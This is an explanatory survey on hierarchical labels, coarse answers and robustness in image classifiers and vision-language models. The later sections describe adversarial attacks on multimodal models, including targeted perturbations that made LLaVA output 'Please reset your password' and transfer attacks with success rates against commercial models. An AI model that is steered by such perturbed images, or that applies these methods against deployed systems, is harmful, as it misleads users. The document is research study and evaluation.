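Dong and colleagues conclude that training against attacks on fine labels gives poor robustness on coarse ones. Their opening chart supports this, but it compares methods only on coarse labels. A later table compares coarse labels with fine ones, giving average accuracy for TeCoA and for two versions of training with label trees, one in ordinary space and one in the curved space. The attack is AutoAttack at 1/255.

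| Label tested | Pictures | TeCoA | Tree, ordinary space | Tree, curved space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | clean | 52.6% | 53.2% | 62.1% |
| Fine | attacked at the fine level | 37.6% | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| Fine | attacked at the coarse level | 46.6% | 48.1% | 63.3% |
| Coarse | clean | 61.8% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Coarse | attacked at the coarse level | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| Coarse | attacked at the fine level | 55.3% | 63.9% | 66.4% |

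TeCoA's training did not include coarse phrases, but a direct attack lowered its accuracy on them by 14.6 points, slightly less than the 15.0-point drop for fine labels. Coarse labels kept 76% of their clean accuracy, compared with 71% for fine labels, so they were not more fragile. The result is still arguably disappointing, because choosing robustly among fewer, broader labels should be easier, as it was for Ma and colleagues' adversarially trained network with the two CIFAR-10 groups.

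The new training raises coarse accuracy by 9.9 points both under attack and on clean pictures, so the attack still lowers it by about 14.6 points. The model mostly learned what coarse labels such as "canine" look like, which plain CLIP and TeCoA never learned well. Most of this gain doesn't require the curved space, since the version with ordinary space already reaches 55.4%, but the curved space matters more for the fine labels.

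The coarse scores also depend on some odd groups. For datasets without a ready-made label tree, Dong and colleagues asked ChatGPT to propose one and then checked it by hand. Their CIFAR-10 tree has a group called "air vehicles" that contains only "airplane", so merging labels leaves that class unchanged. "Horse" is under "wild animals", along with "frog", while cats and dogs are "domestic animals". A model that labels a horse a "domestic animal" would be marked wrong, even though the answer is sensible.

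### From coarse to fine and back

Attacks on coarse labels also reduce accuracy on fine labels. With TeCoA, they lowered fine accuracy by 6.0 points, from 52.6% to 46.6%, which is 40% of the damage from a direct attack. Attacks on fine labels lowered coarse accuracy by 6.5 points, or 45% of the direct damage. Coarse attacks therefore didn't carry over better than fine ones, as they should have if they were more general. A simpler explanation is that the phrases "wolf" and "canine" have similar embeddings, so a change that moves a picture away from one often moves it away from the other.

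One score in the table looks wrong. With the curved space, the model got 63.3% of fine labels right on pictures attacked at the coarse level, but only 62.1% on clean pictures. A net gain is surprising, even though an attack on "canine" could push some pictures towards the right breed. This is probably not a typing error, because the paper's supplement has the same pattern for a second setting of the model (62.4% attacked, 61.7% clean), though not for a third. The transfer test may have used a different selection of pictures, which would make that row unreliable for this model.

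If the score is right, it is a reason to ignore the coarse phrases and look up the fine label's group instead. On the pictures attacked at the coarse level, the model chose the right coarse phrase 57.1% of the time and the right fine phrase 63.3% of the time. A correct fine label always belongs to the correct group, so the lookup would have been right on at least 63.3% of those pictures, 6.2 points more than the coarse phrases.

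An attacker who knew about the lookup would target it instead, and its accuracy would fall. But the merging argument applies again because the coarse label comes from the fine one, so the lookup should be correct at least as often as the fine label is under direct attack, which is 42.7% of the time here. How much higher its accuracy would be depends on how many of the wrong fine labels belong to the right group, which Dong and colleagues didn't measure.

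## Answering "vehicle" when unsure between car and truck

Most of the tests so far fixed the level of the label in advance. A system can also choose a coarser label when it is too uncertain to give a fine one, as the stopping rule did for the blurred cat.

### Trading detail for accuracy

Deng and colleagues set out in 2012 to give as much correct information as possible while keeping accuracy above a chosen level, such as 90%. They count an answer as accurate if it is the true fine label or any label above it in the tree. They measure its information by how many fine labels it rules out:

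information = log₂(all fine labels) − log₂(fine labels under the answer)

Suppose the fine labels are "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck". A correct answer of "cat" narrows the four possibilities to one, so it scores 2 bits. "Animal" narrows them to two and scores 1 bit, while "entity" leaves all four and scores 0. A wrong answer also scores 0.

For each picture, the system computes a score for every label in the tree and returns the label with the highest:

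score = (information + λ) × probability

The number λ is a bonus for being right, however general the answer. These invented probabilities show the rule at work on a photograph of a cat, with λ = 2:

| Photograph | P(cat) | P(animal) | Score of "cat" | Score of "animal" | Score of "entity" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.90 | 0.96 | 3.60 | 2.88 | 2.00 | cat |
| Slightly blurred | 0.50 | 0.92 | 2.00 | 2.76 | 2.00 | animal |
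| Heavily blurred | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.00 | entity |

With λ = 0, the system would still answer "cat" for the slightly blurred picture, because 2 × 0.50 is more than 1 × 0.92. With λ = 20, it would answer "animal" even for the sharp picture. Deng and colleagues search for the λ that just reaches the required accuracy on held-out pictures. They prove that, under a mild condition on the probabilities, no other rule with the same accuracy gives more information.

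They tested the rule on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Their classifier predated deep networks and got only 41.5% of fine labels right. With no accuracy requirement, the rule's answers were true 70.5% of the time and carried slightly more correct information than the fine labels did (0.423 against 0.415, where 1 is the maximum). At a required accuracy of 90%, the system gave a fine label for 28% of pictures, an intermediate label for 55%, and the useless label "entity" for 17%. A modern classifier would need coarser labels much less often.

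The rule can also help with objects from classes the classifier wasn't trained on. Deng and colleagues removed five classes from training, including "ambulance" and "German shepherd". An ordinary classifier would mislabel every picture from those classes, but theirs often gave a correct general label.

Later systems choose the level in other ways. *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (2019) replaces the search for λ with a network that learns which level to answer at. Goren and colleagues use a probability threshold and propose an algorithm to guarantee a target accuracy.

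These accuracy targets are averages over pictures like the held-out ones. If the held-out pictures are sharp and the camera then goes out of focus, the target may no longer hold. The classifier might give "truck" a probability of 0.95 for a blurred cat, and the rule would then answer "truck" instead of a coarser label.

### When the coarse decision is the hard one

Answering "vehicle" works best when the classifier is unsure between labels in the same group, such as "car" and "truck". Liu and Zhuang studied photographs of skin lesions, with 40 fine labels arranged in a four-level tree. They found that 70% to 74% of fine-label errors came from one four-way decision near the top, which put the lesion in the wrong group. When they supplied the correct answer to that decision, fine accuracy rose from about 57% to about 79%. The choice of method made much less difference, at most 1.3 points at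 any given depth.

Moving one level up from a wrong fine label helps little if the system has already chosen the wrong branch of the label hierarchy. A label that covers both melanoma and harmless moles also doesn't help a doctor who needs to tell them apart. For lesions like these, improving the coarse decision would help more than improving the distinction between subtypes.

Liu and Zhuang's own network makes a separate decision at each branch of the tree. On photographs of aircraft, 46.2% of its errors still had the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary network of about the same fine accuracy. On skin lesions, it roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 31.4 to 16.4 percentage points. A smaller gap helps with hedging because the rules above rely on the network's probabilities. Tuning λ on held-out pictures can compensate for overconfidence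 on average, but not for each individual picture.

The tree also lets a network learn from incomplete labels. A clinic may have confirmed the broad type of a lesion without recording the subtype. When Liu and Zhuang reduced three-quarters of the training labels to the broadest level, their network's accuracy at that level fell by 0.4 points. An ordinary network lost 3.7 points when they trained it to spread its probability evenly over the possible subtypes. They didn't test blur or attacks, so the study doesn't show whether their network's coarse decisions would stay accurate under either.

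### A guarantee from noisy copies

Unlike an accuracy target, which is an average, a certificate covers a single picture. Randomized smoothing is the usual way to get one for a large network. The system makes many copies of the picture and adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then labels all the copies with an ordinary classifier and returns the most common label.

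If the most common label has a share of more than τ among all possible noisy copies, it remains the most common one under any change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

R limits the overall size of the change, not the change at each pixel value. Φ⁻¹(τ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability τ. For τ = 0.75 it is 0.674, so with σ = 0.25, R is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17. For τ = 0.95 it is 1.645, and R rises to 0.41.

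The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the noisy copies labelled "car" from the rest. If 75% of the copies fall on the "car" side, the original picture must lie 0.674 standard deviations from the boundary. Moving the picture that distance straight towards the boundary lowers the share to 50%, where another label could tie. Any other arrangement of the labels would require a move at least as large, so no smaller change can bring the share down to 50%. The same geometry is why, as explained earlier, a classifier that is 99% accurate under heavy noise can still have a mistake close by.

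### Labelling every pixel of a street scene

A driving system may need segmentation, which gives every pixel a label such as "road", "car" or "person". A certificate for the whole picture would fail if a single pixel was unstable. An earlier method, SegCertify, avoids this by giving no answer for unstable pixels and certifying the others.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, noticed that unstable pixels often switch between related labels. A pixel that is "car" in some noisy copies and "truck" in others is "vehicle" in all of them. Their method works like this:

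1. Make ten noisy copies of the picture and average the network's probabilities at each pixel.
2. Find the gap between the two most probable labels. The smaller the gap, the coarser the level assigned to the pixel.
3. Make at least 100 new noisy copies and label them. If a pixel's level is that of "vehicle", count "car", "truck" and "bus" all as "vehicle".
4. Certify the label if a statistical test shows that its share exceeds τ. Otherwise, give no answer for that pixel.

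On Cityscapes, a 19-label set of photographs of mostly German streets, the method keeps a pixel at the finest level if the gap between its two highest averages is more than 0.25. If a pixel's average is 0.48 for "car" and 0.40 for "truck", the gap is 0.08, so the method moves to a coarser label.

Step 3 needs new copies because the test in step 4 is valid only if the label and its level were fixed before anyone looked at the results. If the system instead tried four levels on the same 100 copies and kept whichever looked most stable, each level would have its own chance of passing by luck, so the risk of a false certificate could be up to four times as high as stated.

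Anani and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance that any pixel in a picture is falsely certified. A Cityscapes photograph has about two million pixels, so the test for each one has to be very strict. By their formula, a pixel must get the same label in at least 98 of 100 noisy copies to show that it would get that label in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies.

### How much is "vehicle" worth?

Counting certified pixels would reward a system for giving vague labels, so Anani and colleagues also score the information. A certified label that is correct earns

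1 − log(fine labels under it) ÷ log(all fine labels)

Each pixel's score is Deng and colleagues' measure of information, divided by its largest possible value so that a correct fine label earns 1. A wrong label or no answer earns 0, and a picture's score is the average over its pixels.

Cityscapes' standard grouping puts six of the 19 labels under "vehicle": car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. "Vehicle" therefore has a score of 1 − log 6 / log 19, or about 0.39. "Human" covers only "person" and "rider", so its score is 0.76.

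The table compares SegCertify, which uses only fine labels, with the new method on 200 pictures from each collection. COCO-Stuff contains everyday scenes and has 171 labels. Both methods used 100 noisy copies of each picture and τ = 0.75.

| Pictures and noise | Radius R | No answer, fine only | No answer, adaptive | Score, fine only | Score, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
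| Cityscapes, σ = 0.50 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| COCO-Stuff, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 20% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| COCO-Stuff, σ = 0.33 | 0.22 | 28% | 18% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| COCO-Stuff, σ = 0.50 | 0.34 | 45% | 32% | 0.31 | 0.35 |

On COCO-Stuff with σ = 0.33, the share of pixels without an answer fell by ten percentage points, but the score rose by only 0.02. Each newly certified pixel therefore added about 0.2 on average, far less than a correct fine label adds. Many of the new labels must be very general or wrong, and some pixels with a certified fine label may have changed to a coarser one.

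The adaptive method helps most near the edges of objects. On Cityscapes with σ = 0.25, the fine-only method gave no answer for 19.3% of pixels near an edge and 5.1% of other pixels. The adaptive method lowered these rates to 13.7% and 3.7%.

Some of the confusions are between dissimilar things. "Building" and "person" are one of the pairs of labels that unstable pixels switch between most often, and the most specific label that covers both is "obstacle". A car should avoid either, so "obstacle" is still useful for steering, but it doesn't distinguish a person, who might step into the road, from a building.

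### What the certificate leaves out

Anani and colleagues leave out the root of the tree, "everything", which would certify every pixel but have an information score of zero. They also tried using a single level of the tree for all pixels. The coarsest level gave the most certified pixels, but the adaptive method had the highest information score at every noise level and number of copies they tried.

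A certified label can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the label is stable. With fine labels only, the information score is the share of pixels that are both certified and correct, so the table shows how often certified labels are wrong. On COCO-Stuff with σ = 0.33, the fine-only method certified 72% of pixels, but only 52% of all pixels were both certified and correct, so about 20% had a certified wrong label. On PASCAL-Context, another set of everyday scenes, with σ = 0.50, it certified 59% of pixels, and 15% of all pixels were both certified and correct.

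A radius of 0.17 is small for such large pictures. A Cityscapes photograph has about 6.3 million pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads a change of size 0.17 evenly over all of them, each moves by less than a fiftieth of one level on the 0-to-255 scale. Moving every value by a full level makes a change of size 9.8, about 58 times the radius. But the certificate would cover a change of 43 levels to a single value if the others stayed the same.

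Blur easily exceeds this limit. In the earlier example of a row of pixels that crosses from dark to light, a very mild blur changed two values by 50 levels each. That is a change of size 0.28 from a single edge in a single row. The certificates are therefore almost useless against blur, though the method might well give sensible answers for blurred pictures.

### Certificates for blur

The same voting idea works for blur if the copies are blurred by different amounts. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) relies on the fact that applying a Gaussian blur of α and then one of β gives the same result as a single blur of α + β, where α and β are the squares of the blurs' widths. An attacker's blur therefore adds a fixed amount to the random blur the system applies.

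Li and colleagues compared several ways of drawing the random amounts of blur and found that the exponential distribution, in which small amounts are common and large ones increasingly rare, allows the largest certificates. This distribution is memoryless, which means that if you keep only the amounts above α and subtract α from each, the results follow the original distribution. So if an attacker blurs a picture by α, the votes on its copies are distributed exactly like the votes on copies of the original picture with more than α of blur.

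This makes the guarantee easy to derive. Let m be the average amount of random blur and p the share of votes for "cat" on the original picture. A fraction e^(−α/m) of the copies have more than α of blur. In the worst case, all the votes against "cat" come from those copies, so their share after the attack is at most (1 − p) · e^(α/m). "Cat" still wins if this is below one half, which is true whenever

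α < −m · ln(2(1 − p))

The formula also shows how much more blur a certificate could cover with a coarser label. Suppose m is 10 and the votes on a picture of a cat are 80% "cat", 18% "dog" and 2% "truck". The certificate for "cat" covers α up to about 9.2, or a blur width of 3.0 pixels. If the system counts "cat" and "dog" together as "animal", that label has 98% of the votes and its certificate covers α up to about 32, or a width of 5.7 pixels. Li and colleagues certified only the fine labels, but the proof works for any grouping chosen in advance.

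The tests used 500 pictures from each of three collections, with up to 100,000 blurred copies per picture. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. The last two columns show accuracy under the stronger of two attacks that search for the most harmful amount of blur.

| Pictures | Greatest blur width | Certified and correct | Smoothed network, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
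| MNIST digits | 6 pixels | 90.6% | 91.2% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 pixels | 63.6% | 65.8% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet | 6 pixels | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |

The certified figures are within about two points of the attacked ones, so the proofs miss very few safe pictures. The comparison with ordinary networks is less informative because Li and colleagues trained their own networks on blurred pictures and the ordinary ones only on clean pictures. That training alone might account for much of the difference. The protection also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, of which the ordinary ImageNet network got 74.4% right.

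Combining blur with other changes makes certificates harder to get. The certified share was 32.8% for ImageNet pictures that an attacker may blur by up to about 3 pixels, shift by up to 10 pixels, and change in brightness and contrast by up to 20%.

The proof needs two blurs of the same kind to combine into a single stronger blur of that kind, which motion blurs don't do. Averaging three neighbouring pixels with equal weights twice gives the weights 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, whereas a single longer motion blur would have five equal weights. Defocus blur has the same problem. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) handles blurs like defocus by training a second network to imitate them, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how good the imitation is. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) instead limits how fast the smoothed classifier's output can change as the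 blur gets stronger. It also covers combinations of changes, but only changes that, like Gaussian blur, combine into a single change of the same kind.

Brückner and Lomuscio's motion-blur certificates for CIFAR-10 are exact proofs that involve no random sampling. Voting has a 0.1% chance of error, but it works on ImageNet-sized networks and images.

### Could an attacker force a vague answer?

If a system answers "animal" when its confidence in "cat" is low, an attacker can try to lower that confidence so the system gives only the coarser label, instead of trying to make it call a cat a dog.

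Under Deng and colleagues' rule, this should often be easier. In the sharp photograph above, "cat" has a probability of 0.90 and "animal" 0.96. If the attacker moves probability only from "cat" to "dog", the answer becomes "animal" as soon as "cat" drops below 0.72. To get the answer "dog", the attacker would have to raise "dog" from 0.06 to more than 0.72. A test that counted only true answers would miss the first attack, because "animal" is true, but the information score would drop.

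Anani and colleagues' certificates don't rule out this kind of attack either. Their theorem is that a certified pixel keeps its output for every change within the radius, but the calculation only guarantees that "car" keeps more than half of the votes, and the system needs more than three-quarters to give an answer. Suppose "car" has 80% of the votes and σ is 0.25. In the worst case, a change of size 0.10, which is within the radius of 0.17, lowers its share to 67%, and the system gives no answer. The system would also choose the level again for the altered picture, so the attacker might turn "car" into "vehicle" by narrowing the gap between "car" and "truck".

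The attacker still can't get a contradictory label certified, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. As long as "car" has more than half of the votes, any label that doesn't include cars has less than half, so it can't reach three-quarters. Within the radius, that pixel can only get the label "car", a broader label that includes cars, or no label.

Neither Deng and colleagues nor Anani and colleagues tested an attack designed to produce vague answers, so their results don't show how small an image change could produce one in practice. If a car brakes whenever it can't identify what is ahead, labelling a stretch of road "obstacle" or leaving it unlabelled could be as disruptive as giving it a wrong label.

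## Models that answer in words: is "an animal" a mistake?

A vision-language model can answer "animal" without a label tree because it answers in words. People often use a general word for something they can't see clearly, and a model trained on their descriptions can learn to do the same.

Suppose a user asks for one word that describes a photograph of a cat, and the model writes the most probable one. These probabilities are invented:

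| Photograph | cat | dog | fox | rabbit | animal | other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Blurred | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Blur spreads the probability of "cat" over several similar animals, which leaves "animal" as the most probable single word, at only 0.28. But if people rarely wrote "animal" in the training captions, the word might get only 0.10, and the model would write "cat" for a picture that could almost as easily show a dog.

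A user can also ask for general answers. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to "output a more general but correct label instead" when it isn't confident about a fine label.

### Scoring a true but general answer

A test that accepts only the exact label counts "animal" as a mistake. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, give it partial credit. They first have to match the model's free text to a label in the tree, which their program does like this:

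1. Remove capital letters and punctuation, and use CLIP to measure how similar the answer is to every label.
2. Check whether any of the ten most similar labels appears word for word in the answer, and then check all the others.
3. If none does, look for labels that share a run of four, three or two words with the answer.
4. If that fails too and the best candidates are nearly tied, choose a group that contains several of them.
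5. Otherwise, choose the most similar label.

When several labels fit, the program picks the most specific one. The researchers matched 416 answers to labels by hand, and the program chose the same label for only 47.1% of them. Its other choices were usually close to theirs, so average scores are more reliable than the score for any one answer.

The score compares two paths through the tree, one leading to the model's answer and one to the true label:

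hierarchical precision = labels on both paths ÷ labels on the answer's path

hierarchical recall = labels on both paths ÷ labels on the true path

Precision falls when the answer contains something false, and recall falls when it leaves out something true. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For a photograph of a cat with the path animal, mammal, cat, the scores are:

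| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mammal | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| dog | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| animal | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures leave out the root of the tree, which Snæbjarnarson and colleagues include. With a root called "thing", "truck" would get some credit because a truck and a cat are both things. "Dog" would still score higher than "animal", 0.75 to 0.67.

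F1 therefore gives the false answer "dog" a higher score than the true answer "animal", because "dog" implies "mammal", which is true of the cat, and "animal" does not. But "mammal" always scores higher than "dog". Suppose the true path has d labels, and a wrong answer at the same depth shares c of them. The wrong answer scores c/d. An answer that stops at the last shared label scores 2c/(c + d), which is higher because c is smaller than d. The wrong answer can therefore outscore only true answers that are more general than the last shared label.

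That ranking is acceptable if the user needs only the group. A program that counts mammals in forest camera pictures gets the right count from "dog" but can't use "animal". The ranking is bad for an animal shelter searching its photographs for a lost cat, because the search would skip a cat labelled "dog", while someone could still check the pictures labelled "animal".

The shelter could use a standard variant called F0.5, which gives precision more weight and scores "animal" at 0.71 and "dog" at 0.67. Deng and colleagues' information score is stricter and gives "dog" a zero. Reporting precision and recall separately avoids choosing one weighting for every user.

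Scoring precision and recall separately also shows how models differ. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues asked eight models "What species is this?" about 6,000 photographs from iNaturalist. LLaVA had the fewest exact matches, but its precision was high and its recall low, so its answers were often general but relatively rarely wrong. GPT-4 had the highest recall but not the highest precision, because it gave more specific answers and more of them were wrong. Changing the prompt to make answers more or less specific usually raised one score and lowered the other, though GPT-4 could improve on both.

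The same paper's results on OVEN, a collection that includes food, aircraft and landmarks, look unreliable. GPT-4's answers contained the right label 78.9% of the time, which should give an average precision of at least 0.79, but the paper lists 0.168. Either the program matched many correct answers to the wrong place in the tree or the precision column contains an error.

### When answers at different levels disagree

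Models name broad groups more accurately than species. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), 18 models answered open questions about the same organisms at different levels of the biological tree. On average, they named the phylum correctly 72.5% of the time, the class 54.5%, the family 38.2%, the genus 24.7% and the scientific name 12.3%.

The phylum question was easier than the class question mostly because it was easier to guess. Half the pictures show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so a program that always answered "Chordata" would score 50%. The models gained 45% of the remaining points. The same calculation at the class level gives 49%.

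Averages also can't show whether a model's answers about one photograph agree with each other. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested this with about a million multiple-choice questions. For each photograph they asked a question at every level of the tree, with four options from that level. The three wrong options were the labels that another model rated most similar to the picture. The table compares how often a model got the most specific question right with how often it got all the questions about a photograph right.

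| Model | Photographs | Most specific level right | All levels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plants | 63.0% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | Birds | 87.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | ImageNet objects | 86.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Plants | 55.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Birds | 75.0% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | ImageNet objects | 85.6% | 21.1% |

When GPT-4o chose the right plant species, it still got at least one broader group wrong 44% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a model recognises an anemone fish but doesn't choose "vertebrate" three levels up the tree. GPT-4o was right at every level for 35.5% of the plants, but would have been right for 63.0% if it had looked up the broader groups from the species it chose. The gap is widest for ImageNet's objects, perhaps because WordNet's general terms for them, such as "instrumentality", are unfamiliar.

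Tan and colleagues argue that the language model is the bottleneck in open models. Changing the prompt barely helped, even when it included the whole tree. They also trained simple classifiers on the image features after the image encoder, after the layer that converts features for the language model, and at the language model's last layer. These classifiers did about equally well at all three points, so the visual information was still present in the last layer.

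The researchers then tested the language models on text-only questions about the same trees. LLaVA-OV-7B's language model scored 11.6% on the animal tree, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scored 52.1%. A model that can't place a species in its class from the name alone will probably struggle to do it from a photograph. The text and picture results were strongly correlated.

GPT-4o doesn't fit this explanation. It scored 96.9% on the text version of the animal tree, but it got every level right for only 43.0% of the photographs. It identified the species in 63.8% of the photographs, so mistaken species account for only part of the gap. Tan and colleagues limit their claim to open models because they couldn't examine GPT-4o's internals.

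Further training on the picture questions improved the open models' text answers more than their picture answers. Tan and colleagues take this as support for their argument, but the result could also count against it. If missing knowledge had been the only obstacle, the picture answers should have improved about as much as the text answers.

### Captions under attack

An attack on a caption can change more than one label. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) gave LLaVA several image encoders and attacked each version with full access to its gradients. The untargeted attack used 100 steps of a PGD variant to make the correct caption less probable. A stronger version tried several correct captions for each picture.

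They scored the results with CIDEr, which measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with captions people wrote for the same picture. The table shows scores on 500 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. FARE is the hardened version of CLIP described earlier. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on attacked pictures and their captions at a much larger scale.

| Image encoder | Clean | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
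|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also trained on attacked pictures | 112.8 | 84.1 | 56.2 |

The encoder made most of the difference. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked pictures but kept the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model's average score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it still failed completely under the stronger attack.

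CIDEr can't show whether the captions became more general. If the reference caption mentions a cat, "an animal on a window sill" and "a bear on a window sill" both fail to match the word "cat", although only the first is true.

In the example captions at 8/255, LLaVA with the FARE encoder described a photograph of a cat as "A black bear walking on a log". For the same photograph, it described a fish swimming in a tank with Sim-CLIP, another hardened encoder, but still mentioned a cat with AdvXLCLIP-L. Both wrong captions named an animal, but they were as specific as the correct answer and included invented surroundings. On the three-label path used above, "bear" would score 2/3 for both precision and recall, the same as "dog".

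Random noise had a similar effect on a photograph of a giraffe. With FARE, LLaVA's caption changed from a giraffe to a zebra at the third of five noise levels and to a dog at the fifth. With Sim-CLIP, it changed to a zebra only at the fifth. Neither version's captions included "an animal" at any level.

A targeted attack can aim for any sentence, even one unrelated to the picture. In one of Malik and colleagues' examples, the version with Sim-CLIP responded to a picture of a bowl of soup with "Please reset your password". In a test of 25 pictures with three target sentences each, targeted attacks on the ordinary CLIP encoder succeeded almost every time at both 4/255 and 8/255.

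Adding random noise to an attacked picture before the model processes it can undo much of the damage. With ordinary CLIP, this raised captioning scores from near zero to about the level of the hardened encoders and barely affected results on clean pictures. The noise still helped when the attacker planned for it, but Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop an attacker who knows the whole defence and adapts to it.

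A perturbation that works against one image encoder may fail against another. At 4/255, perturbations computed on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP lowered that model's COCO score from 126.5 to 3.0. The version with FARE used the same language model but scored 117.4 on the same perturbed pictures, almost the same as on clean ones. The success of an attack on a model whose encoder is secret therefore depends on how closely that encoder resembles the open ones.

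### What commercial models report

Attacks computed on open models change what commercial models describe. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs of photographs and altered the first in each pair, within a perturbation budget of 16/255, so that a model would describe the second instead.

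To judge success, they had the commercial model caption both the altered photograph and the target photograph. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. These are the success rates:

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, from 2025 | 23.4% | 49.2% | 26.8% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
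| New attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| New attack, model reasons before answering | 46.1% | 74.0% | 51.0% |

Four older attacks never succeeded against these three models in a smaller test of 100 pairs. Reasoning made little difference, probably because the language model can only reason about the features the image encoder passes on. The paired photographs come from separate collections, and most pairs probably show unrelated things, so many of the successes must have changed the coarse label too.

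M-Attack's success rate used to be much higher. The paper that introduced it, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), reports more than 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Newer models may be harder to fool, but how researchers judge success can also explain a large difference. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) uses the same kind of caption comparison but counts an attack as successful if the similarity is at least 0.3.

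The lower threshold can count a general answer as a successful attack. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat to make a model describe a dog on a lawn, and the model writes "an animal on some grass". If the judge rates the caption's similarity to the target at 0.4, the attack succeeds under the lower threshold and fails under the higher one. The caption may still be true of the original photograph. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* also uses a keyword test, in which GPT-4o checks whether the caption mentions or implies any of three words chosen for the target. This test should be less likely to count "an animal on some grass" as a success, because "animal" doesn't imply "dog".

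*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that its targeted attack, also at 16/255, succeeded 80% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o. GPT-4 detected that something was wrong with the picture in 10% of cases, and GPT-4o in 24%.

The wording of the question also affects the result. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested whether models still recognised the original object in altered pictures, using two questions. The first was a yes-or-no question about whether the picture was a photo of the object named by the true label. The second was "What is the main object in this image?" The paper's strongest attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 in 59% of cases with the first question and 79% with the second. For GPT-4o, the rates were 50% and 67%.

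If both questions covered the same pictures, then for at least 20% of them Claude accepted the true label but gave an answer to the open question that was marked wrong. Some of those answers may have been true but general, such as "animal" for a cat. Naming the object in a yes-or-no question may also make "yes" more likely. The open model Qwen2-VL showed the opposite pattern, with success rates of 89% on the yes-or-no question and 79% on the open one.

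### Does blur make answers more general?

No study appears to have directly tested whether blur makes a model's answers more general or makes them wrong. Researchers could blur photographs in steps, ask the model an open question at each step, and track hierarchical precision and recall separately. If the answers became more general but stayed true, recall would fall while precision stayed near 1. If the model gave wrong labels instead, both would fall.

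The closest published example is a single photograph in Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*. They asked Claude 3 Opus where the picture was taken, applied five levels of defocus blur, and had the model state its confidence each time:

| Blur level | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Togetsukyo Bridge in Arashiyama, Kyoto | 90% |
| 1 | Kyoto, Japan | 80% |
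| 2 | Kyoto, Japan | 75% |
| 3 | Kyoto, Japan | 70% |
| 4 | Lake Como, Italy | 75% |
| 5 | Lake | 60% |

The answer becomes more general from the sharp picture to level 3 but stays correct. If the full path of labels is Japan, Kyoto, Arashiyama and the bridge, "Kyoto, Japan" has a precision of 1 because both its labels are correct, and a recall of 1/2 because it includes two of the four. At level 4, the model gives a specific place on the wrong continent, with slightly more confidence than it had in the right city. The answer "lake" is general again but wrong, because the bridge crosses a river.

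The same study could supply more evidence, because the researchers checked more than 3,700 answers from three models by hand. However, they marked each answer only as correct, incorrect or a refusal, with no separate category for general answers. As the pictures got worse, the models' stated confidence didn't fall at the same rate as their accuracy. Defocus blur made refusals more likely than the other kinds of damage did, so some models stopped answering instead of giving a general answer.

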